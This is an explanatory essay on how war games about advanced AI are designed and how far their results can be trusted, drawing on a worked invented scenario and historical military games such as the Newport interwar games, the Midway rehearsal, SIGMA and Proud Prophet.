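# War games about the future of AI: what they show and how their design can decide the result

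## What a war game about AI is and how one is played

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles, and those decisions change what happens next. Prussian officers developed the modern form in the 1820s to practise battles. Since about 2017 researchers and officials have used it to study how governments and companies might behave as artificial intelligence becomes much more capable. One player may act as the president of the United States, another as the head of an AI company, and in some games someone plays the AI system. The players bargain, invest and keep secrets for a few hours, while a facilitator leads the game and tells them the results of their decisions. Many of these games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary.

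Specialists disagree about what counts as a war game. NATO defines it as a simulation of a military operation that follows specific rules, data and procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) does not adopt that definition because it leaves out the players. It instead defines a war game as one in which the players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions. This definition suits AI better, since many AI games contain no battle. The term "tabletop exercise" is similarly loose. It refers to a short game that people play mainly by talking around a table or online. *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?* (Tingstad, Wong and Savitz, 2020) treats tabletop exercises as distinct from war games, though the two share some elements. But organisers of AI games use both names for much the same thing.

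A war game differs from other ways of studying the future because its players' decisions shape what happens. In a computer simulation, someone sets the starting values and the program works out the rest. In a written scenario, the author has already made everyone's decisions. *AI 2027*, a well-known story about the arrival of AGI, drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, but its readers cannot change what the president decides. A forecasting survey collects dates or probabilities from experts, but one expert's answer does not change the situation the next expert judges.

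These methods can overlap. A war game may use a computer model to work out the result of a missile strike, although the UK handbook warns against mistaking the model for the game. As a rough test, if events would run the same way without the people, it is not a war game. An analyst can rerun a computer model thousands of times with one value changed, but a war game needs its players brought together each time, and the handbook lists limited repeatability among the weaknesses of war games.

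### The parts of a game, and one turn of play

Designers begin with a question, such as whether two rival governments would accept inspections of each other's AI data centres. They might then invent two countries, Arden and Belmar, and two companies, Apex in Arden and Boreal in Belmar.

They then write the scenario, which describes the situation when play begins and the events before it. In this scenario, it is January 2030. Apex has an AI system that does most of the work of its own research staff, and Boreal is about six months behind.

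Four teams each play one role and receive a private briefing sheet. Arden's government faces an election. Belmar's government believes that whichever country reaches AGI first will dictate terms to the other. Apex's chief executive has promised her investors a new model by summer. Boreal's head of research secretly doubts that his system is safe.

Each turn covers six months, during which each team makes one public move and one private move. Each company also has six units of computing power to divide between research and safety testing. It rolls one die for every unit it puts into research, and at least one six gives it a breakthrough. The chance of a breakthrough is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%, with all six units in research, and 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%, with three. Safety testing lowers the risk of an accident, and the facilitator judges by how much.

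The facilitator opens the turn by announcing that Apex's system has found a serious flaw in the software that runs Arden's power grid. The teams have twenty minutes to negotiate. Arden offers Belmar mutual inspections, and Belmar will accept if Apex slows its research while officials settle the terms. Arden's president takes Apex's chief executive into the corridor and comes back with a promise that half of Apex's computing power will go to safety testing.

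Then the teams write down their moves. Both governments publicly announce talks. In private, Apex breaks its promise and puts all six units into research, while Boreal splits its units evenly. Belmar orders its intelligence service to steal Apex's model.

The facilitator then decides what each move achieves, which is called adjudication. She can use a rule, dice, a computer model or somebody's judgement. The rules cover research, so Apex rolls six dice and gets a six, while Boreal rolls three and gets nothing. They don't cover theft, so the facilitator consults a security expert in the room, settles on a one-in-three chance, and rolls a 2, which she counts as success. She sends private notes telling Belmar that it has the model and Apex about its breakthrough. She tells the whole room only that talks have begun.

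So the next turn starts from a situation that nobody scripted. Arden thinks it is close to a deal, and Belmar does not know that the stolen model it holds is already out of date. If Apex had kept its word, it would have rolled three dice instead of six, and the inspectors might have had a better chance.

Real games follow much the same cycle. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the early versions of Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running AI games. Each game had four to eight turns, and each turn stood for one or two years. Negotiation, private moves and public moves alternated with the facilitator's updates on the state of the world.

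The debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals what the teams hid from one another, and the players discuss what surprised them. Avin and his co-designers also had players record any disagreement with the rulings, as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. In the invented game, Apex's chief executive uses the debrief to explain why she broke her promise. She may never have meant to keep it, or she may have changed her mind on the way back from the corridor because she realised that nobody could check. The designers would draw quite different conclusions about inspections from those two answers, and they could not tell which was right from the written moves alone.

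Last, the organisers write an after-action report, an account of what happened and what they conclude from it. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Elizabeth Bartels, a game design specialist at the American research organisation RAND, complains that too many reports give the findings and leave out the design. If the organisers of the Arden and Belmar game reported only that "the talks failed after a theft", they would be accurate, but readers would not learn that the theft depended on odds one person chose on the spot.

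### What a game can be for

Many games are meant to teach, while policy games are meant to inform a decision or research. Bartels has sorted policy games into four types, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on these types in its study of the game Intelligence Rising.

In a system exploration game, people who each understand part of a problem play it out together so that the designers can see how the parts fit. A RAND game on AI and deterrence was somewhat like this. Yuna Wong, who worked on it, describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It explored whether conflicts escalate at machine speed when machines make the decisions, in a scenario that gave autonomous weapons to China, the United States, Japan and South Korea. The designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without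 anyone caring much. In play, the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game" after the first deaths.

An alternative conditions game is closer to an experiment. The designers run it several times, change one thing, and compare what players decide. For example, they could run the Arden game ten times with theft possible and ten times without it. *Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) discusses RAND's games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, which allowed comparison across different players and conditions.

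An innovation game is meant to find options that nobody had thought of. For example, a team might propose that a neutral third country host the largest data centres. Wong cites a remark by Thomas Schelling, an economist and RAND war gamer, that people, however intelligent, cannot list things that have not occurred to them.

An evaluation game tests an existing plan against some standard. If Arden had a draft inspection treaty, the designers could have capable players try to cheat on it and see where it failed.

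A game's purpose determines how much its result can support. A result supports a claim only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a teacher wants students to feel how secrecy destroys trust, so she makes spying easy in the scenario and drops a hint to any group that seems too honest. Trust collapses, the students remember it for years, and it was a good class. But it is very weak evidence that secrecy destroys trust between real governments, because trust would have collapsed in her classroom whether or not that claim is true.

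A good teacher also adapts to each class. Someone testing a claim has to avoid this, because runs can only be compared if everything else stays the same. The teacher also measures success differently, by whether players learn something, even if the game world would not have produced it unaided. In an essay on military education, Bartels points out that players in open-ended role-play can also learn wrong lessons that the game strongly reinforces, so instructors need to correct them afterwards.

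Intelligence Rising has one of the fullest published records of any AI war game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it is mainly a teaching game, and they acknowledge that facilitators push narratives during play.

The UK Ministry of Defence handbook says that the line between teaching and analysis is not rigid, and that a game designed for one is likely to help with the other. The same passage also quotes Francis McHugh's 1966 advice to choose one of them as the main aim. A teaching game can reasonably be used to suggest a hypothesis, but another game or another method is needed to test it. Bartels makes the related point that new ideas come from many runs, with changes to the scenario, roles and rules, and with people doing analysis between runs.

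A game built to test has limits too, because players make artificial decisions in an artificial setting. In War on the Rocks, Bartels advises using war games to learn, not to prove things. She adds that a war game is the wrong method for getting a number as an answer. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, likewise holds that war games can show why and how an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a crisis.

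### Why people turned to games for AI

Forecasters usually start from the past. They can extend a trend in chip sales or test scores, but they have no earlier case of governments and companies dealing with AGI. Reactions are also hard to predict. Arden's best move depends on what Belmar will do, which depends on what Belmar believes about Apex, and a single analyst loses track after a few such steps. In a game, each team has to work out only its own moves, and the players see how those moves combine as they play.

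Avin and colleagues make this case more formally, using conditions from two earlier writers on method. Edward Parson suggests that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on several actors' interacting decisions, the options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. J. Scott Armstrong adds that large changes should be likely and that the decision-makers should be in conflict. Advanced AI plausibly meets all five conditions.

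Meeting the five conditions shows that the alternatives to a game are weak, but the game may still get the answer wrong. Because there is no track record, designers also have little to check their results against, a problem Bartels raises about any game set in the future. People who accept all five conditions could therefore still disagree about the games' value. Those who trust the players' judgement will see the games as the best evidence available, while those who doubt that anyone today can act convincingly as a president facing AGI will see mainly a record of what people today imagine.

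### Who runs them

The first exercise in the series that became Intelligence Rising took place in July 2017, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give 2018 as the year the game originated. Its designers came largely from British and American universities. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods first published in 2019, argues for high-quality role-play and connects the game's development to that argument. By the end of 2019 the team had held over 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. The 2024 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024.

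The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, reports that its tabletop exercise has been run more than 30 times. According to the group's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, and past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

RAND claims the largest number of games. Its undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* cites "hundreds of immersive simulations" by its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Participants face a national crisis, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Individual after-action reports rest on far fewer runs. One covers four runs of a scenario about a robot insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Another, on a scenario about an AI-designed virus,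 draws on ten exercises with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

### Design effects

A design effect is a result that comes from how the designers built the game and would appear whether or not it is true of the world. The early Intelligence Rising games, for example, began in the near future and covered between 4 and 16 years, and the designers sped up technology to fit dramatic changes into that span. Someone who watched thirty of these games would repeatedly see AI transform society within a decade or so, but would learn nothing about when that will happen. Avin and colleagues explain that they could not realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, wanted an engaging game, and thought decision-makers should prepare in case change does come quickly. They also mention the bias in every debrief.

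When a game assumes fast AI progress, the players' behaviour is still worth studying if the question is how rivals treat each other under that condition.

Other design effects are harder to spot. Suppose both companies neglect safety testing in run after run of the Arden game. Real companies may behave this way under pressure. Or the players may have neglected testing because they knew from the rules that caution would lower their chance of a breakthrough from 67% to 42%, but could not calculate the risk of an accident, which was left to the facilitator's judgement. More runs under the same rules would not show which explanation is right.

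## What war games told military planners, and where they misled them

Military planners have played war games for two hundred years, and some of the wars they simulated were later fought. Their record should show how far to trust a game's result. It also shows that a game can fail planners in three ways. The result may be wrong, leaders may ignore a correct result, or someone may change the result to protect a plan.

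In the Prussian game of the 1820s, known as Kriegsspiel (German for "war game"), officers gave their orders to an umpire, who moved troops on a map and worked out losses with dice and tables. General staffs took it up because officers could practise command and learn from their mistakes without marching an army around or getting anyone killed. Junior Prussian officers also met to dispute whether a tactic would really have the effect that the game's rules gave it, according to the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider in *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with two specialists on naval games.

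Prussia's victories in the 1860s and 1870s made war gaming attractive abroad. German officers passed it to Japan late in the 19th century, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, and Japanese naval leaders said insights from their games had helped them beat Russia in 1904–05. The Hoover Institution recounts that William McCarty Little began using war games in his lectures at the new U.S. Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, in 1886.

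### Newport and the war with Japan

Between the world wars the college mainly studied how the American fleet could defeat Japan. Each year's big game usually began with a Japanese invasion of the Philippines, then an American territory. Until 1933 the navy planned to steam straight across the Pacific and relieve Manila, a strategy nicknamed "the through ticket". Student officers played both sides, and each side could wreck the other's plans. Several of them later commanded the Pacific war, including Ernest King, William Halsey and Raymond Spruance.

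The 1933 game had the clearest effect on policy. Norman Friedman, a naval historian who photographed most of the surviving games, tells the story in the Hoover discussion. The American side won the sea battle, as it usually did, because it had more ships. But Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, noticed that most of the American battleships had damage below the waterline. They would stay afloat only as long as their pumps ran, and the southern Philippines had no floating dry docks or repair yards. The Japanese ships would go home for repairs and come back. In any case, Manila had fallen long before the fleet could arrive. Van Auken's report went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the navy, who replaced the through ticket with a step-by-step advance across the Pacific, which is how the navy later fought the war.

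Van Auken's point doesn't depend on the game's gunnery tables, because anyone could count the dry docks. An army officer commented afterwards that the army had known for years that Manila would fall. So the game mainly put a known weakness in front of the one person who could act on it. Intelligence had not managed this, since the plan stayed the same even after American codebreakers learned that Japan knew it and had a good counter to it.

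Friedman's account still leaves open whether the report was the only cause of the change of plan. Planners who act on a warning usually can't find out whether it was true. The war couldn't test this forecast, because the navy never sailed straight for Manila.

The college also learned by comparing results across its games. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in its war gaming department, says that Van Auken's staff recorded the games of 1928 to 1933 in one large table that listed each side's forces, the route the American players chose and the losses. When the navy asked whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, the college went through its results and advised against it, because when a cruiser sank, most of its torpedoes were still on board.

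A map game could also show events that would never be allowed in an exercise with real ships. In a game played the year after Van Auken's report, the American fleet slipped out of Pearl Harbor and went north, and the Japanese commander spent weeks looking for it. Letting two real fleets miss each other for that long would have been hard to justify, given the expense of sending them to sea. By doing it on a chart, the players learned how much scouting matters in an ocean of that size.

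The Newport games were also wrong in several ways. The designers left lucky hits out of the damage rules, so no ship in the games could blow up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941. Naval intelligence was poor, and the staff did not know what Japanese torpedoes could do. Americans played the Japanese side and, Friedman says, played it as Americans, so nobody foresaw how little effort the Japanese navy would put into protecting its own ships. The players also expected a war between the United States and Japan alone, and did not imagine that Japan would attack the European colonies in Asia at the same time.

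According to Friedman, one of Newport's errors was deliberate. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, thought the Washington Naval Treaty was a bad deal and used game results to argue against it. He had overstated the power of British guns, and with the correct figures the American fleet did rather better. Falsifying a game's inputs to discredit a treaty is the same offence as changing its result to protect a plan.

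All this makes Chester Nimitz's famous claim about the games hard to take literally. Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote long after the war that officers at Newport had gamed the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". But he attended the college in the early 1920s, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Nimitz Way* notes, so he was not a student when the later games were played. According to Logel, the quotation "was really solidified as myth in 1962", and the archive holds the letters between the college and the retired admiral that produced the familiar wording.

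Even if Nimitz meant every word, his claim does not show that the games forecast the war. If hundreds of officers play a war in every way they can think of, almost anything that later happens will have come up in some game, along with many things that never happened. Such practice is still valuable because it makes officers hard to surprise. Logel prefers a speech that Nimitz gave to the graduating class days before Pearl Harbor, in which he claimed only that the college had taught them to think about a problem in a similar way and to act independently.

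### The carriers that came back before Midway

The best-known story of a rigged war game comes from the Japanese navy. From 1 to 4 May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku gathered his senior commanders on the battleship *Yamato* to play through his plan for capturing Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game as chief umpire. The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so only *Kaga* sank, and it reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, the Americans sank both of these carriers and two others.

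In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), museum curator Rob Doane gives reasons to doubt the moral of this story. No record of the game survives, and the story comes from a single eyewitness, Fuchida Mitsuo. He led the air attack on Pearl Harbor and co-wrote a book about Midway in 1951 for Japanese readers who had turned against their wartime leaders.

Fuchida was an unreliable witness. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that they were still in their hangars. He also claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender, which later research proved false. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*, made the case against him at length, although Fuchida has defenders. Parshall and Anthony Tully nonetheless call the game "four days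 of scripted silliness" in *Shattered Sword*, their history of the battle. If Doane is right that nobody but Fuchida can confirm the overruling, that part of the case against Ugaki depends on a witness Parshall himself distrusts.

Even if Fuchida was right about the dice, Ugaki may have made a sound ruling when he reduced the umpire's nine hits to three. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the same carriers, dropped dozens of bombs from high altitude and hit nothing. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage. The dice result was therefore right about two of the ships that would sink but wrong about the cause, and three hits was closer to the truth than nine. If Ugaki had let the result stand, people would now cite a coincidence as an astonishing prediction.

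Bringing *Kaga* back is even easier to defend. In a comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a hobbyist's blog, a reader credits the naval writer Alan Zimm with the argument that there was no point in playing the next exercise without the carrier. The post itself says that after the game Vice Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, received an order to keep half of his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships in case American carriers appeared. A blog is weak evidence for this order, but if it was given, the planners did learn something from the game.

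The story also becomes more impressive as people retell it. In *H-006-1*, an official account by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, the officer playing the Americans does exactly what Nimitz later did, and the umpire rules it impossible. That would be a far more impressive forecast than the event Fuchida described, which was a lucky roll for some land-based bombers.

Fuchida's wider complaint is a better reason to suspect the game. He wrote that every operation, from Midway to the later assault on Hawaii, went off without the slightest difficulty because Ugaki kept setting rulings aside. An umpire can justify one correction by pointing to how badly high-altitude bombers aim, but a long run of corrections that all favour the same side is much harder to justify. Friedman also sees a difference in method. At Newport each side tried to make things go wrong for the other, while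 the Japanese carried out their operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong with it. Critics later made much the same complaint as Fuchida about the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued over how to stop North Vietnam from supporting the Viet Cong insurgents in South Vietnam. One of them, Walt Rostow, believed that limited bombing, with the threat of more, would persuade a government to stop backing an insurgency. Officials called the resulting strategy graduated pressure.

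The Pentagon ran ten games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967 under the name SIGMA, and two of the 1964 games dealt with this strategy. The first, on 6–9 April, had three teams of about fifteen people and two moves, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third China. A control team of experts judged the moves without fixed rules and wrote the next situation. The September game had no Chinese team. General Earle Wheeler led its North Vietnamese side, according to Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Players in the series were unusually senior, and included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the air force, Curtis LeMay.

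The bombing failed in the September game. American aircraft struck the North in the game's April 1965, but the American team looked for signs that Hanoi was halting its offensive and found none, and Viet Cong attacks increased at once. In *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel of historians on these games, Jacob Ganz lists other details that closely matched real events. Players had American marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and the real landing came on 8 March. They also foresaw more than 500,000 American troops and large protests at home.

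Retellings make the forecast a little broader than it was. War on the Rocks quotes the game's director, who wrote in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment". The rest of his sentence limits this to the air and commando raids that South Vietnam could carry out at the time, not everything the United States Air Force could do. Mark Moyar, a historian on the Hoover panel, similarly objects that SIGMA mostly tested graduated pressure, while the military chiefs wanted heavy bombing from the start. He thinks the heavy bombing of 1972 helped bring North Vietnam to a peace agreement. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in the region, holds that bombing stiffened North Vietnamese resolve. The games cannot settle this disagreement because the players hardly tried heavy bombing from the start.

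The control team decided what bombing achieved, so the bombing's failure in the game was a judgement by experts. Schneider says that some of those who played the North Vietnamese side had commissioned or heard RAND's research on the Viet Cong, and that the research also influenced the control team. RAND had interviewed about 145 prisoners and defectors and concluded that the insurgents were united and highly motivated. But Elliott places the Pentagon briefing on this research after the Gulf of Tonkin incidents of August 1964, which is too late for the April game. To the extent that the research did shape play, SIGMA let senior officials experience what specialists already believed.

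Most writers treat SIGMA as the standard case of an accurate game that leaders ignored. H.R. McMaster, a historian and retired general, says on the panel that Bundy thought the results too pessimistic. Johnson faced an election in November 1964 and wanted an option that let him avoid choosing between war and withdrawal. Bundy's brother William, another official, later described the planning that spring as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Schneider suspects that the games served the same purpose. If she is right, they helped the administration by keeping the military chiefs busy, and their results hardly mattered.

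Moyar's reading is less damning for Johnson and suggests that "ignored" is the wrong word. He thinks Johnson already expected a long and bloody war but believed that the United States would lose most of East Asia if South Vietnam fell. A president who believed that could accept everything SIGMA forecast about bombing and still send troops. The games tested whether a strategy would work but showed little about the consequences of defeat.

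The next year's game is a clearer case of neglect. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, it ran from 26 to 30 July 1965, with middle- and senior-ranking officers and officials but no cabinet members. The organisers had planned a briefing of several hours for the top decision-makers, who cut it to thirty minutes, and the director complained about this in three paragraphs. By then it made little difference, because Johnson had held his main meetings on 21 and 22 July, and he announced the troop increase on the 28th, during the game.

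### Proud Prophet and nuclear escalation

Nobody can check Proud Prophet against real events, because the war it simulated never happened. In November 1981 Thomas Schelling proposed a large crisis game to Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, to test whether NATO's plans for a war with the Soviet Union would work under pressure. Play began on 13 June 1983 and involved several hundred people. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the most senior US military officer, secretly made the top decisions through stand-ins, partly because Weinberger thought people would play differently if they knew he was taking part.

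Frank Jones reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article for the US Army War College. The Soviet side released a biological agent in Bonn, invaded, and then used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When the front began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet side replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, followed by strategic weapons against military targets. The strategic weapons also hit cities. Each side used a hotline to explain what it was doing, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered a general nuclear strike, the last stage in NATO doctrine. About half a billion people died in the game.

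Paul Bracken, who kept a chronicle of the game, says that it led two participants, Weinberger and Vessey, to throw out several strategic ideas at once, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. This claim is hard to check because the Pentagon has released the after-action report only with heavy deletions, and Jones notes that the findings are not in it. Jones's account relies mainly on Bracken, on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, and on an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. People who built or recorded a game may well remember its effects correctly, but they are not neutral judges of its importance. A document linking the game to a dated change in the war plans would be much better evidence.

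It is also hard to credit Proud Prophet with Reagan's caution about nuclear war, because he had other reasons for it. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* calls him one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War, and he received his first full briefing on the nuclear war plans in February 1982, sixteen months before play began. According to the National Security Archive, his adviser Robert McFarlane also passed him reports throughout 1983 from a KGB defector about how anxious the Soviet leaders were. The game may still have affected Weinberger, but the order of events alone cannot show that it changed the president's mind.

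Some of the game's lessons are more trustworthy than others. One was that the United States had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. American planners had expected the Soviet Union to accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes, but in the game the Soviet side retaliated. Americans played that side, though, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so real Soviet leaders might have reacted differently. The game gives better evidence about NATO's doctrine, which the American side followed stage by stage through to the last.

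The after-action report says that signals one side considers simple and clear are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". This point is even stronger because both teams were American. They shared a language, training and many assumptions, yet they misread each other. Washington and Moscow would probably have done worse.

### Why nobody can give a success rate

These cases can't show how often war games get things right, partly because most of the record is unavailable or little known. According to the SIGMA II-65 report, the agency usually held senior or cabinet-level games three or four times a year. At that rate it would have held thirty or forty in a decade, not counting games for lower ranks or those run by other organisations and countries. Only a few are still well known. Some of the Newport games are lost, and others survive only in the files of the navy's war planners.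 The Hoover Institution has collected more than 3,000 items on war games and put perhaps 600 to 700 of them online, and the Naval War College's later games have yet to be declassified.

The games that people remember are not a fair sample. The official who ran the late-summer SIGMA game published his results in 1985, after everyone knew how the war had ended. If the bombing had worked, he would have had much less reason to publish them. The college had an interest in repeating Nimitz's praise. Failures become famous only when they make a good story, as Midway does, so a game that gave a dull and mistaken answer in 1964 would be forgotten.

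If war games had no predictive value, and one in fifty resembled a later event by luck, four hundred games would still produce eight apparent successes. A reader who knew about only those eight would conclude that war games can predict the future.

Finding the missing games would not be enough to calculate a success rate, because someone would still have to decide what counts as a success. SIGMA produced many statements, from the date of a landing to the mood of the American public, and a scorer could pass or fail the game by choosing among them. The navy acted on the 1933 warning, so the warning was never tested, and there was no nuclear war to compare with Proud Prophet. The reason for a failure can also be disputed. Ugaki either corrected a wrong result or altered one to protect his plan, and the only witness is unreliable. To get a rate, someone would have to choose the questions in advance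 and count every miss as well as every hit, as experimenters have since tried to do with role-play on smaller conflicts.

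## How a game can teach its designers something they did not put in

The designers of a war game write its scenario and rules and choose who plays, so it is fair to ask how they could learn anything from it. If Apex and Boreal race each other in the Arden game, the designers may have learned only that they built a game about racing. Nobody can give a success rate for war games, so answering the question requires looking at how new information could get into a game.

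### The argument at RAND

In 1964 three RAND analysts, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, argued about whether a game can teach its designers something they did not put in. They wrote about crisis games, in which teams play rival governments in a confrontation, and circulated their drafts by internal mail. Levine republished the whole exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (1991) because he felt the issues were still relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on the war gaming blog A Horse of Peas.

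A Horse of Peas sets out Levine's objections. He argued that acting out one scenario makes it feel more real to players than the many they never played, so they go from thinking it plausible to thinking it probable. The scenario is "ersatz history", set in a future that departs from present events, and the players are "ersatz people", who differ from the leaders they stand for. Levine thought that together these could bias even the hypotheses that came out of a game. He also expected people to read a result as a policy conclusion if the report worded it like one. On this view, designers get their own assumptions back from a game in a more persuasive form.

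In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists created rival games to understand what nuclear weapons would do to war and politics. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. Both groups were studying the same world, so the difference must have come from the games or the people who played them. Anyone who had seen only one of the games would have had no way of noticing that the game or its players had shaped the result.

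Perla and McGrady, who are enthusiastic about gaming, describe a later case in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011). In June 2001 former senior officials played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider a serious overestimate. At that rate one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection. At a rate of three, chosen here only for comparison, it would lead to 27. Nunn told Congress afterwards that he had "determined from our wargame" that public health was now a matter of national security and that the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but with ten infections per case the players would have been desperate even if the country had prepared fairly well, so their desperation was poor evidence that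 it was unprepared. The designers later acknowledged that choosing the rate had been a serious dilemma, since too low a figure could also have misled people.

Schelling's reply was mostly about what a game can do that one analyst cannot. He defined a game as having at least two separate decision centres, neither of which knows everything the other is planning or deciding. Designers can therefore watch one team misunderstand another's threat, which an analyst working alone can't do because he knows what he meant by his own. Schelling compared the designer to an artist who hides a face in a drawing. The artist can't tell how hard the face is to find because he already knows where it is, so he has to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, someone who writes a diplomatic signal can't tell how clear it is to others. The teams in Proud Prophet presumably thought their hotline messages were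 clear when they wrote them.

Schelling put the point more sharply in a 1987 essay that Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. Games motivate people, help them remember a map, and let officials criticise their own government's policy while pretending to be someone else, but he concedes that none of this shows that ordinary analysis could not reach the same insights. He then gives what he calls an "impossibility theorem", which Yuna Wong cites, that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him.

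The theorem is hard to deny, but it shows only that an analyst needs other people, who could just as well read his draft and criticise it. Schelling's argument for games also depends on his earlier point about separate decision centres. Some ideas occur only to a person who has to answer a move that a rival has just made.

The players also need different blind spots from the designers. Perla and McGrady worry about what they call the "sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out whatever would embarrass their own side. They doubt any game about the Iraq war could have been realistic without something like the abuse of prisoners by American guards at Abu Ghraib, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Military designers and players would probably all have failed to imagine it or preferred not to mention it.

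Jones defended the scenarios, arguing that a designer could get a useful picture of the world three or four years ahead by taking today's newspapers and adding tomorrow's equipment. In 1964 he expected that in 1970 the Arab–Israeli conflict would still exist and Greece and Turkey would still be quarrelling over Cyprus, and he was right about both. He claimed only that he could think of worse methods, such as refighting the last war. His defence is reasonable for a game about Cyprus but much weaker for one about AGI, where people disagree most about the equipment itself.

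RAND's gamers addressed the problem. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reports on three of RAND's games and discusses how a game's structure affects the players' decisions and how violence escalates in games compared with real crises.

### Where new information comes from

In the simplest case, a player knows something the designers do not. Suppose an engineer plays Boreal's head of research. When Arden proposes inspections of data centres, she points out that Boreal could rent computing power in another country, where no inspector would look. The designers had never thought of this, but they can ask other engineers whether it is true. The answer doesn't depend on what else happened in the game, so one run is enough, and it doesn't matter whether she was convincing in her role. But the game itself adds no evidence that she is right, so the designers are relying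 on her expertise.

An interviewer might have got the same fact out of her if he knew what to ask. War on the Rocks argues that players bring professional beliefs and ways of interpreting events that may never come up in an interview. Lincoln Bloomfield organised political exercises for senior officials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the late 1950s. In a 1984 article that A Horse of Peas quotes, he wrote that nobody has a satisfactory model of how governments make security decisions, so a designer has to write a crude one or rely on the one in experienced people's heads. He therefore thought that games with inexperienced players taught the players a great deal but had little value for policy.

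Designers can also learn what their own assumptions imply, because the consequences of a rule still have to be worked out after the rule is written. In the Arden game, suppose the two governments agree that each company will put no more than half of its computing power into research. The agreement delays the first breakthrough by an average of only a little over two months. If both companies race, they roll twelve dice between them each turn, and the chance that at least one company gets a breakthrough is 1 − (5/6)¹², or about 89%. Under the agreement they roll six dice, and the chance is still about 67%. The average wait for the first breakthrough rises from 1.13 turns to 1.5, and each turn is six months.

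The designers wrote the dice rule, so they could have worked out before anyone arrived that halving research on both sides would cause very little delay in the game. They might easily not have done so until an irritated player asked what the treaty was for. The finding applies to real research only if research works like these dice, and playing the game again will not show whether it does. Once the designers have done the arithmetic, they no longer need the game to support it.

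A participant in some early crisis games described a less artificial lesson to the American broadcaster WGBH: speed often mattered more than numbers. A platoon might be enough to confront Soviet forces if it could arrive within 24 hours. If it could not, the players needed a company, and if the company was not there within 72 hours, they needed something larger still. They all knew that delay was bad, but apparently had not appreciated that it also increased the force they would need to act at all. A sceptic can assess each step of that reasoning without caring who won, although the troop numbers depend on somebody's judgement about how the Soviet side would react.

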